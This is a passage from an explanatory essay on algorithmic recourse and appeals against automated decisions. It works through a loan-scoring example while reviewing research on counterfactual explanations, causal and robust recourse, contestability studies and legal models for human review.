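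A percentile is still only a guess at what people find difficult. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which the usual measures often didn't match people's preferences. The researchers then interviewed 43 participants in two sessions. In the first, they compared pairs of suggestions, which let the researchers estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. A measure with these personal weights predicted the preferred suggestion 84% of the time, a 34% improvement on standard measures such as closeness. The lender would have to ask the loan applicant to know whether 16 months in the same job would be easy for her or would mean, for example, turning down a move abroad.

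*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) surveys other user research and reports similar findings. People prefer personalised plans to generic ones and are more satisfied if they can state their preferences. They are also more willing to accept an automated decision if the advice that comes with it seems reasonable. Feasibility seems to matter mainly when the advice is almost impossible to follow.

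The 43 participants chose between suggestions, but none of them had to spend 16 months following one. The computational research is even further from practice, because it applies advice to records in old or simulated datasets and assumes that people follow it exactly. Its results show how a model would judge the altered records, but not what would happen to applicants advised by a real lender or employer.

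### Side effects of a change

The loan applicant reaches 9 with a higher income only if nothing else changes. If she has to move to a new employer to earn £50,000, her years in the job fall to 0 and her score is 10 + 0 − 4 = 6. The lender refuses her again, even though she has done what it suggested. After a year in the new job she would reach 9, still four months sooner than if she had stayed in her old one. Her details would then be (5, 1, 1), as the original calculation specified, but the calculation did not show how she would get there or how long it would take.

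Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) made this criticism of counterfactual explanations in *Algorithmic Recourse*. They proposed searching for the action that requires the least effort, instead of the set of details closest to the person's own that would be approved. To work out an action's effects, their method uses a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others and on unobserved circumstances.

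In one example, someone earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. If only one of the two changed, the salary would have to rise to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that a higher salary also raises the balance. The method first calculates how much of this person's balance their salary doesn't account for: 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, which leaves $2,500. It then sets the salary to a new value, say $85,000, and recalculates the balance as $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000. Since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, a $10,000 rise in salary is enough.

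Side effects can therefore make advice easier to follow, as well as making it fail. Karimi and colleagues tested their method on 50 people refused credit by models trained on German data. Advice that ignored causal links required on average 39% more effort than theirs for one type of model and 65% more for another. One 32-year-old man would have been told to wait six years, whereas the causal method suggested applying a year later for $800 less credit.

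These savings are real only if the equations are right. The researchers assumed which features affect which, and estimated the strength of those effects from the same credit data. They leave the example of a better-paid job to later work, because taking one directly changes two of the model's inputs, income and length of employment.

### Advice that survives a new model

Suppose the applicant stays in her job for the 16 months, but in the meantime the lender raises its cut-off to 10. She now scores 9, so the lender refuses her. She would have needed to stay for 20 months.

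Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, tried to build in a margin for such changes. Their method, ROAR, looks for advice that would work even under the least favourable model in a chosen range:

minimise over x′ the largest value, over all model shifts δ in the range, of loss(f_δ(x′)) + λ × cost(x, x′)

The loss is a penalty for failing to win approval from the shifted model f_δ, and λ sets the weight of the person's effort relative to that penalty. The program finds the shift that would most undermine the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats. In the loan example, the lender might expect its next model to give between 2.5 and 3.5 points for each year in the job. In the worst case, 2.5 points, the applicant would need 2.8 years in total, so the safe advice is to stay for nearly 22 more months instead of 16.

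The researchers tested ROAR on pairs of datasets. They computed advice from a model trained on the first dataset, then measured the share of altered records that a model trained on the second would approve. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a common type of linear model, with the average cost in brackets. Costs are comparable only within a row.

| Difference between the two datasets | Closest counterfactual | Cheapest actionable change | ROAR |
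|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected coding errors (German credit) | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Different years (Californian small-business loans) | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Different school (Portuguese students) | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

The ordinary advice failed about half the time, even when the only change was that somebody had corrected mistakes in the data. ROAR's advice failed much less often but usually required two to four times as much effort as the easiest actionable change. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) later reported worse results, with ROAR's advice changing at least half of all features. With a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the average recommended change was larger than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data. Such advice is robust because almost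 any model would approve someone who had followed it, but few people could follow it.

*RecourseBench* (2026), a common test bed for recourse methods, shows that newer methods still face trade-offs between changing few features, keeping the result realistic, remaining valid when the model changes and computing quickly.

### Many people following the same advice

The lender's cut-off might also rise because of the advice. Suppose the lender can fund 40 loans for every 100 applicants, and a score of 9 admitted the top 40. If 20 of the people it refused then raise their scores to exactly 9, there are 60 qualified applicants for 40 loans. The lender has to choose among them, and those who only just reached 9 are the first to be refused.

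*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), an early simulation, had applicants compete with newcomers and others who had acted on advice. Recourse stayed reliable under only a small set of the conditions tested. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) measured the effect of competition on four real datasets and two artificial ones, keeping the scoring model fixed and moving only the cut-off. When every refused person who could reach the old cut-off made the effort to do so, their overall chance of acceptance was barely higher than if nobody had acted.

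Jabbari instead plans the advice for everyone at once. An algorithm predicts how far the cut-off will move, sets higher targets to allow for it, and decides which people to advise at all. On Californian income data, the share of refused people who were later accepted rose from 9.6% to 51.4% as the limit on each person's effort was raised sixfold, but the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Personal targets achieved the highest acceptance rates overall, but giving everyone the same raised target worked about as well with an average effort of 0.61.

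The number of loans was fixed throughout, so whenever someone got one by following advice, someone else missed out. This makes the choice of whom to advise sensitive. In one of Jabbari's tests, the algorithm gave advice to 84% of the men who could have used it and 67% of the women, and men's chances of acceptance improved about twice as much as women's. Withholding advice from people who are unlikely to succeed spares them wasted effort, but it also stops some of them from competing for a loan.

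### Changing the score or improving the outcome

A credit score is supposed to predict whether someone will repay. Under the loan rule, the applicant who stays in her job for 16 months gets her loan, while the one who has just moved to a job that pays £20,000 more scores 6 and doesn't, although she can probably afford the repayments more easily. The rule may reward time in a job because people with steady jobs have tended to repay, but that doesn't mean staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay. Advice based only on the score can be perverse. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

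König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguished acceptance, which means changing the prediction, from improvement, which means changing the thing predicted. Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Cough drops might get an infected visitor through the door, whereas a vaccination lowers the risk of being infected. Their method therefore changes the condition in the optimisation problem:

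minimise cost(action), subject to P(good outcome | the action and the person's current details) ≥ γ

γ is the confidence that the person or the organisation asks for, such as 95%. The method considers only actions that change causes of the outcome. If the model's average score after the action matches the true probability of a good outcome, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t), where t is the model's cut-off. With γ at 95% and a cut-off of 50%, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%.

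The researchers compared this method with counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse on four simulated or partly simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In one dataset, an employer judged programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Both older methods produced recommendations only for cosmetic changes, such as posting more updates, and almost nobody who followed them became a better programmer. The improvement-focused method produced recommendations to get a degree or more experience. Its recommendations also remained valid when the researchers retrained the model on the same data, while those from the older methods often did not.

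A degree takes far more effort than a busy GitHub page, so an applicant who needs a job this month may reasonably prefer the page. The researchers accept that gaming a model can be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. But an employer that promises to hire applicants who follow cosmetic advice commits itself to hiring people it knows to be unqualified, and if it makes no promise, the applicant's effort may be wasted.

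*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows when acting on recourse advice is wasted effort because the model is later retrained. Suppose many rejected programmers install a tool that posts updates to GitHub automatically. When the employer retrains its model on data that includes them, GitHub activity no longer predicts skill, and the new model gives it little or no weight. Advice avoids this problem if knowing that an applicant acted on it tells the employer nothing about their ability beyond what their new details already show. This condition can fail when the advice changes a symptom of ability, like GitHub activity, or when such symptoms determined who received which advice. In the paper's experiments, counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse often became invalid after retraining, while improvement-focused recourse stayed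 valid in a wide range of settings.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) connects advice aimed only at changing the prediction to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. With such advice, the model becomes less accurate, the organisation has to keep redesigning it, and applicants chase "moving goalposts".

However, improvement-focused advice does not solve the problem of limited places. The 2025 analysis assumes a fixed cut-off, but if a hundred programmers earn degrees and the employer still has ten vacancies, most of them will be rejected. The method also requires knowledge of what causes the outcome, which organisations seldom have in reliable form. Identifying those causes is even harder in hiring, where people disagree about what a good employee is.

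### People whom no permitted change can help

A retired applicant with a fixed pension of £40,000 who has never missed a payment would score 8 points under the loan rule. He cannot raise his pension and has no job to stay in, so unless he goes back to work, the lender will refuse him for as long as it uses this rule.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a way to find people who have no recourse, meaning that no change they could make would get them approved, before a lender deploys its model. For each person, a program lists the combinations of details that they could attain, called the *reachable set*, and runs the model on each one. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it approves none, the program has proved that the person has no recourse, provided the list is complete. If the list is incomplete, the program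 gives no verdict. The sets depend only on what people can change, so a lender can reuse them to check any number of models.

The researchers tried this on three consumer-credit datasets, using indisputable constraints, such as that a person with two more years of account history is also two years older. In the home-equity loan data, 22% of people refused by a logistic regression had no recourse, as did 31% of those refused by a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). In the other two datasets, the share without recourse ranged from 0.2% to 29%.

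Programs that only look for advice can hide the problem. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, gave impossible advice to 42% of the people refused by another tree-based model of the home-equity data. It gave no advice to another 43%, about half of whom did have an option. Only about 15% received advice they could follow, although 78% had some way to win approval. Simple constraints also hide the problem. About 99% of the people whom the logistic regression refused appeared to have recourse when the only constraints were basic rules about which way each feature could move and which values had to be whole numbers.

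Finding no problems does not prove that everyone has a realistic option, because individuals face limits that no general list includes. The method also handles only features with discrete values, so the researchers had to divide quantities such as income into bands. But when the method finds a problem, it can be easy to fix. On the home-equity data, two tree-based models were equally accurate, but 22% of refused people had no recourse under one and 31% had none under the other. Ustun and colleagues traced a similar problem in credit-card data to a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted. They suggested asking instead whether the person had defaulted *recently*, because that answer can change over time.

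Lenders are unlikely to discover these cases from their own results, because they only learn whether the people they approve repay. If the retired applicant would have repaid a loan, the lender's data will not show it.

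## What recourse research offers an appeal procedure, and what it leaves out

### Two senses of recourse

In computer science, recourse usually means a computed list of changes that would get a person approved. In ordinary English it means a way to put things right, such as a complaint to an ombudsman. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, defend recourse in a broad sense close to the ordinary one, in which people have recourse if they can get harmful decisions reversed and know in advance that they can.

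One argument for recourse is that people have little reason to make long-term plans if they cannot count on recovering from setbacks. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a refused loan upsets the whole plan. In a New Jersey study cited to support this argument, 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another.

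Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls a good *modally robust* if it delivers a benefit in many possible situations, not only the actual one. Friendship is an example, because a true friend would still favour you if you lost your money. Recourse is also modally robust, because it lets people reverse the refusal they received and others they might have received. It therefore gives peace of mind even to people who never use it. They also make a Kantian argument that human dignity involves choosing goals and directing one's own life, which people can do only if they understand the rules that constrain them.

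A lender should not reverse every refusal that hurts someone, because some applicants cannot afford the loan. But applicants can reasonably ask for a way to overturn a wrong refusal, and for a realistic chance of meeting the lender's standard later if the refusal was correct.

A computed list helps people meet the standard if the data is right, the model stays the same and they can make the changes. It does not help someone whom the lender has confused with another person. A benefit that depends on so many conditions is not robust in Pettit's sense, so the argument supports computed lists only as part of a larger arrangement. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also think that people need appeals as well as recourse in the narrow sense. In their view, someone who cannot appeal the decisions of a system full of errors is at least as badly off as someone who faces an error-free system that offers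 no understandable way to change its decisions. In a later summary under the same title, Alfano (2023) counts correcting the record as a form of recourse.

### What computed recourse adds to an appeal

Computed recourse gives people figures they can check. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of telling an applicant that an extra $5,000 of income would have led to approval. If the applicant already earns $5,000 more than the lender recorded, they have grounds for an appeal.

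The same methods can find people for whom no change would work, such as the retired man on a fixed pension. A deployer that knows this can send his case to a human reviewer instead of advising him to improve. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) describes how to avoid creating such cases by training models that offer most people a route to approval, which did not reduce accuracy in the experiments. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also suggest limiting how much effort the advice can require. If even the easiest option exceeds that limit for many people, the problem probably lies outside the individuals.

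Comparisons between groups provide evidence that no single applicant could collect. One proposal is to measure how far, on average, the refused members of each group are from approval. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) explain in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that critics objected to this measure because two groups can be equally far from approval even when one would find it harder to reach. For example, another year of work experience may be much harder to get for someone who looks after a parent. A comparison between groups can therefore support a complaint about the rule only if it measures burdens realistically.

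Finally, a deployer can promise to honour its advice. Wachter and colleagues proposed that a lender should do so even if the model has since changed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe two ways to do this, based on how criminal law treats new rules. Under the American ban on retroactive punishment, a new law cannot disadvantage someone for what they did before it took effect. By analogy, the lender's advice would remain valid indefinitely or until a stated date. Under the European principle of *lex mitior*, the milder of the old and new rules applies.

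Suppose the loan applicant was told to stay in her job for another 16 months. If the lender then raises its cut-off from 9 to 10, either approach would still get her the loan. If it lowers the cut-off to 8, the milder rule would let her qualify after 12 months. A written promise would also simplify an appeal, because she would only have to show that she did what the lender asked. However, the lender may have to lend to people who score as risky under its newer model, or turn away other applicants if it has a fixed number of loans.

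### The missed payment

Suppose the loan applicant paid on time and her bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. Correcting that entry in her file would raise her score from 5 to 9, and the lender would approve her.

The recourse program never suggests this because it treats the missed payment as fixed, which is sensible if the payment was really late. If it was on time, she may spend 16 months qualifying for a loan she should already have, while the false entry stays on her file, where other lenders can see it.

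In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contesting as an attempt to change a past one. They add that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas someone who contests a decision is looking for an error that the deployer may not want found.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a notice that would serve both purposes. The deployer would list the changes that would lead to approval and invite the person to appeal if their profile should already include them. Otherwise, the person would have until a stated date to make the changes. This would work well if the lender had recorded £30,000 for someone who earns £50,000. But it would not help the loan applicant, whose list covers only her income and time in the job, both of which the lender recorded correctly.

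The lender could solve this by running the search twice, once over the details an applicant can change and once over the entries that may be wrong. The second search would include the missed payment.

Another solution is to let people test corrections themselves. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes that deployers show people the data used about them and let them try a limited number of alternative inputs. If an applicant can prove that an entry is wrong, and the model approves them once the entry is corrected, a lender cannot easily defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Huang and Grote also suggest a limited number of queries. Barocas and colleagues warn that unlimited queries could let somebody reconstruct the model.

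### Wrong rules, missing facts and unwanted systems

Recourse advice is even less useful when the data is right but the rule is wrong. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. A recourse program might have told him to get more work experience. To argue that the employers had discriminated against him, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and he needed evidence that his illness had lowered the result but did not affect his work.

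A person cannot change many of the characteristics that an employer must not use, such as race or disability, so a recourse program leaves them out of its advice. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien point out that this advice can hide both the main reason for a decision and a bias in the model. The same counterfactual explanation will seldom be suitable for both advice and an appeal.

Testing each forbidden characteristic separately is also not enough. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant who is a woman and not white. She would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got an interview as a white man. With five such characteristics there are 31 combinations to check, even if each has only one alternative.

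Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic about what a counterfactual can prove. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would approve an otherwise identical person who earns £30,100. Treating them differently seems odd, and one of the decisions may be wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. The comparison shows at most that the model makes a mistake about someone similar to the applicant.

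This conflicts less with Huang and Grote's view than it seems to. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the model predicted correctly by the deployer's own standards, while Behm complained that employers had used a reason they should not have. Huang and Grote also require only enough evidence to start a review, less than a reviewer would need to overturn the decision.

An appeal can also bring in facts that the model's inputs don't cover. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The detection software may have judged the essay as well as anyone could from the text alone, but the drafts show that the student wrote it. The loan applicant may have missed the payment, but only because her employer paid everyone late that month. No change to her recorded details would express this, so a person has to consider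 it.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want deployers to disclose whether equally good models give different results for a person. Developers could usually have trained many models with similar accuracy that differ in arbitrary ways, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. A model picked at random from the 100 has a 30% chance of being wrong if refusal is right and a 70% chance if approval is right, so the chance of error is at least 30%.

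That is a good reason for a human to review the case, but not enough to overturn the refusal. The 30% is the chance of error before anyone knows which model the lender has picked. Once the lender has picked a model that gives a refusal, it can reply that most of the other models give the same result.

Some people object to the system itself. For example, a tenant may think no landlord should use a credit score to predict property damage, however accurate the prediction. Huang and Grote treat this as a question of whether the deployer can justify using the model at all. They think developers and deployers should have to show that a model is reliable, because ordinary people lack the expertise to test it. This kind of objection fits better in a grievance procedure than in an appeal against one decision, and telling the tenant which of their details would have to change does not answer it.

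### Criticisms of recourse, and the replies

Even as advice, computed recourse depends on assumptions that Barocas and colleagues consider easy to overlook. A program may rate a $5,000 raise as easier to get than six more months in a job, although the raise might take six months of gruelling work. More of something may also not always be better. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, someone who waits too long could pass the target and be refused the loan. Lenders also set interest rates, so a borrower who follows advice on how to get an expensive loan may never learn what would have got her a cheap one. The lender has an incentive to recommend the loan that earns it the most.

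Lenders could personalise the advice, but this creates what Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. To know whether a new job is realistic for someone, the lender might need to know about their health, children and plans to study. People would then have to give up privacy to get advice meant to increase their control over their lives. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the law could require deployers to act in the person's interests when giving advice, as lawyers must for their clients. They also want deployers to disclose how they generate explanations, and researchers to study what successful applicants actually did. A duty to act in the applicant's interests would address the conflict over interest rates, but the lender would still be guessing about much of the applicant's life.

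Advice that leads to approval can also be bad for the person. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job should probably not stay in the old one to improve a credit score. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who gets conflicting advice from research universities, which recommend publishing more, and small colleges, which recommend spending the time on teaching.

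Sullivan and Verreault-Julien respond by treating recourse as a recommendation, not an explanation. They judge recommendations by the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, which measures how well off people are by what they are really free to do and be. Two people with the same income may differ in this respect if, for example, one has depression and needs more support to complete the same training course. On this view, good advice offers several routes that differ in the time and resources they require, but not so many that choosing becomes difficult. In a survey they cite, only 16 of 60 recourse algorithms took the variety of options into account. Offering a choice is better than trying to guess what everyone wants, because applicants can reject routes that would damage the rest of their lives and don't have to tell the lender why.

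A more political criticism is that recourse makes individuals responsible for problems they did not cause. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry about telling a would-be pilot with poor eyesight that risky surgery would solve the problem, since people who decline may blame themselves. They propose a ceiling on effort but would still show options above it, with a warning that these are probably too burdensome. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are warier of such ceilings because the deployer seldom knows what a person can manage, and the warning may discourage people. It would be safer to describe the burden and let the applicant decide.

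Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also consider the objections that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes one refusal so damaging, and that the people who need recourse most have the least time and money to use it. They reply that society can work on both problems, and that people who can pay a lawyer or call in a favour already have recourse. They would let relatives or appointed representatives act for someone who cannot, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer has refused to pay. These are good reasons to distribute recourse more fairly, but they do not justify making someone earn a better decision when the deployer got the first one wrong.

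Critics also worry that advice helps people game the system. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that whether this is wrong depends on whether the model uses the right criteria. If a CV-screening tool rewards the name Jared, an applicant who changes their name to Jared exploits a fault in the tool. But if the tool penalises names common among Black Americans, changing one's name may be a justified defence. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien go further and argue that successful gaming benefits the user, so any objection has to be based on other people's interests. However, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* warns that the benefit may last only until the deployer retrains the model. Appeals based on documents are harder to game because a reviewer can check evidence such as a bank statement.

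### What people want to know before they contest

Most of this debate is about what people ought to receive, but Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked people what they would want. The study, led from Delft University of Technology, used a system that Amsterdam had proposed in 2019 for finding illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, the system would estimate how likely it was that the owner was renting it out illegally, and officials would decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed the project, and the city had not deployed the system by January 2024.

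The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, 16 of them in the Netherlands or Spain. They chose seven people with little knowledge of AI, seven with some and seven with a lot. Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants read a fictional news story about the system, then a letter stating that the city had found their home to be an illegal rental. The letter listed penalties of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone, when they could offer "an explanation for this violation". Finally, they saw an information sheet about the system's purpose, data, model and reasons for flagging them. The street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) contributed most to the risk score.

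Everyone first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but they could not learn this from these scores. One participant asked whether the city was alleging an offence or only a probability of one, and added, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision, to check whether they had broken it.

Participants' next step would depend on their situation. Those who had broken the rules would accept a warning supported by evidence, and those with a licence could show it. Someone who had never rented out their home would find that harder to prove, and only in this situation did some participants want to question the system itself. Recourse would be useless to such a person, who has no violation to stop and can hardly move to another street to lower the score.

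People who knew little about AI mostly did not want to know how the system worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Those who knew more also asked about the data, with bias and privacy in mind. Participants who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the model and how the city had developed it. Almost everyone wanted information that was short, clear and relevant to their case, and one participant suggested putting the details at the end for anyone who wanted them.

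Participants generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen to them. Many also wanted help from an independent third party, ideally with both legal and technical knowledge. They thought challenging the system itself was more feasible if affected people acted together. They thought it unfair for an innocent person to have to correct the city's mistake, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One suggested that officials contact people to check the facts before issuing a warning.

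The study is small, and its participants all had university degrees and were reacting to an imaginary accusation. A few said they would not have read the information sheet at home, and some thought of objections to the system only after reading it. People facing a real accusation might therefore challenge less than these participants did. With seven people per group, the differences between groups are only suggestive, but every participant demanded a concrete reason, which is stronger evidence.

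### A notice for both purposes

A notice can help people either comply with a decision or contest it if the deployer separates the information for each. The table shows what a lender could write to the loan applicant. It draws on Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's wording, the data access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose, and the Delft interviews.

| Part of the notice | What the lender would write |
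|---|---|
| Decision and reason | We refused your application because you scored 5 and our minimum is 9. Our software calculated the score. |
| Recorded data | Your income is £30,000, you have been in your job for one year, and your bank reported one missed payment, in March. |
| Corrections that would matter | Without the missed payment, you would have scored 9 and we would have approved the loan. If the entry is wrong, send us a bank statement. |
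| Changes that would matter | You would also qualify after 16 more months in your job, or with £20,000 more income from the same employer. If you change employers, your years in the job go back to zero. |
| Promise | If you make either change within two years and your other details stay the same, we will approve the same loan, even if our rule has become stricter. |
| Grounds for appeal | You can tell us that the data is wrong, that we misapplied our rule, that the rule is unfair or that we missed something important. You can also object to our use of the software. |
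| How to appeal | Call or write to this named person by this date. Someone else may act for you. |
| Effect on your rights | You can follow our advice and appeal at the same time. Following it does not mean that you accept the decision. |

The corrections come before the changes so that applicants don't spend 16 months making up for a clerical error. A lender with a more complicated model could not list every possible correction, but it could show the entries that matter most and let the applicant test a few others online. Technical details about the model can go on a separate page for people who want them.

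The lender would have to tell the retired applicant in writing that no change within his control would lead to approval. It should then offer him a human review and ask for evidence not used in the score, such as his savings.

Discrimination is harder to address in a letter to an applicant. A lender that does not record race cannot tell her what would have happened if she had been white, and one that records it may not want to test every combination of characteristics. A lender could instead give a regulator or an independent auditor comparisons of refusals and burdens between groups, and name that body in the notice.

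## How a contested decision is reviewed

Suppose the loan applicant appeals and sends the lender a bank statement showing that she made the disputed payment on time. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules set out in unusual detail what the reviewer of such an appeal should read, do and write down. The department later revised the draft, so it is more useful as an example of how to design a review than as a guide to current law.

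### The file and the new evidence

The draft required the reviewer to know the system's inputs, purpose and limitations, and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer also had to consider the available primary evidence, including anything the person had sent. In the loan case, the bank statement is primary evidence, while "one missed payment" is only the lender's record. A reviewer who receives only that record can check little beyond the lender's arithmetic.

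People could say why they wanted a review, identify the information they disputed and add evidence. If a lender had an entry from someone else but no document to support it, the applicant's word was enough to establish that the entry was wrong.

New evidence matters more in appeals against AI decisions than in a court of appeal. American appeal courts normally work from the trial record because both sides could call witnesses at trial, but someone who has only filled in an online form has had no chance to do so.

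Under the draft, the reviewer then had to choose a type of review that could change the result. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a lease because its software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The software counted several breaches of the rental agreement but had no information about an investigation that cleared the tenant of some of them. Running it again would be pointless, so the reviewer has to weigh the tenant's evidence directly. In another version, the data is correct and the tenant has no breaches and has always paid on time, so the reviewer suspects a malfunction and examines the software. If the company cannot repair it, the reviewer decides the case from the evidence alone.

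In the draft's third, weaker example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and ends the review there. If a stranger's debt had been recorded against the customer by mistake and lowered the score, this reviewer would miss it. The customer would have to find the error and use the separate right to correct data.

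### A fresh decision or a check for error

Australian administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, separates two kinds of review. In merits review, the reviewer looks at the facts, law and policy and can make a new decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful and can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, suggested using this system as a model for appeals against algorithmic decisions.

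Either kind of review could help the loan applicant if her bank had recorded the payment wrongly. But if she really paid late because her employer had paid everyone late, the lender followed its rule correctly, and only a reviewer who can make a fresh decision can consider the reason.

The Australian system also offers an easier way to catch mistakes. It is good practice for an agency to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before it decides. A lender could likewise ask about the missed payment before refusing the loan. After the decision, people can request a statement of reasons that sets out the findings on the important facts, the evidence for each finding and the reasons for the decision. In the loan case, the statement would name the bank's report as the evidence for the missed payment, so the applicant would know exactly what she has to disprove.

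Lyons and colleagues compiled their list of features informally, from the lead author's legal training and government experience, and did not test it. They suggested audits for biases built into an algorithm, much as an Australian ombudsman can investigate problems that affect many cases.

### What a successful appellant receives

Reversing the decision may not be enough. The loan applicant also needs the lender to correct her file, or the same entry will count against her next time. Colorado's draft linked reversal and correction by letting people ask for a decision based on their corrected data. California's rules on automated decisions do not mention correction, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, although the state's privacy law contains a general right to it.

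A reviewer who reruns the decision should use the rule that applied on the original date, because the lender may have changed it since. The applicant's corrected score is 9, which met the cut-off when she applied. If the cut-off has since risen to 10 and the reviewer uses the new rule, the lender would refuse her again because it took time to correct its own mistake.

Some decisions cannot be reversed, for example because an employer has filled the job or a landlord has let the flat to somebody else. The draft required deployers to suspend an adverse decision during the review where possible, which helps a tenant facing eviction more than an applicant who never got the flat. The draft did not provide for compensation, which could cover losses such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan taken out while waiting.

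Whatever the result, the reviewer had to state the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to the evidence. The deployer also had to keep a record of who the reviewer was, what training they had, when they worked on the case and why they reached their decision.

### Human experts only on appeal

Organisations often have a person approve each of a system's decisions before it takes effect. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose letting the system decide first and bringing in a human expert only if someone appeals. They compare this with the American federal courts, where one judge normally decides a case and three others hear any appeal.

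One argument for having experts review decisions only on appeal, rather than approve every one, is that experts are expensive and most people will not appeal. Another is that an appellant can supply new information, while someone who approves every decision sees roughly what the system saw. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but then somebody mentions that he has just broken his leg. Such facts are decisive but too rare for a statistical model to include.

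One medical example is an algorithm that ranks patients for kidney transplants. It may reasonably take into account the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might decide a patient there deserves an exception. Another example is software that ranks embryos for fertility treatment. A young patient who can afford another round may accept its ranking, but an older patient with few eggs left may want an embryologist to review it, because a mistake could mean never having a child.

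The comparison with courts also suggests how closely reviewers should check an AI system's decision. Appeal courts decide some questions afresh but overturn a trial court's findings of fact only for clear error, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. Cohen and colleagues would have reviewers defer to software in the same way when it is better than people at the task, such as spotting a suspicious area on an X-ray, but decide afresh when the complaint is that the model is unfair or badly specified.

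Cohen and colleagues give the example of a health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate their needs. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm recommended less help for them. This pattern would be hard to see clearly in any single case, so they suggest sending similar appeals to one specialised team, which could consider them together and develop principles for later cases, as courts do with precedents.

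The proposal's main weakness is that it protects only people who appeal. Suppose an insurer rejects 10,000 claims each month, 500 of them wrongly. Its staff could spend three minutes checking every rejection or, in the same 500 hours, spend an hour on each of 500 appeals. If 100 of the people who appealed had been wronged and the reviewers caught 90% of the errors, 90 people would get their money. Three-minute checks that caught only one error in five would help 100 people, because they would cover all 500 wrongful rejections.

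The efficiency argument therefore depends on how many wronged people appeal and how much reviewers gain from the extra time and evidence. Cohen and colleagues recognise that well-resourced people may appeal more, and suggest free assistants to help the rest, or even a financial reward for winning. But they also consider fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. Those measures would save money partly by deterring poorer people with good cases. An insurer would do better to have its reviewers spend some of their time checking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, which would also show how many errors appeals miss.

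Timing is another difficulty in medicine. Surgeons have to transplant a kidney within a day or two of removing it, and an appeal is too late once another patient has received it, so the Hawaiian patient would need to challenge their ranking before a kidney became available. Cohen and colleagues present their idea as a research proposal and say that little direct evidence compares ways of combining people and AI.

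### Legal tests of a real review

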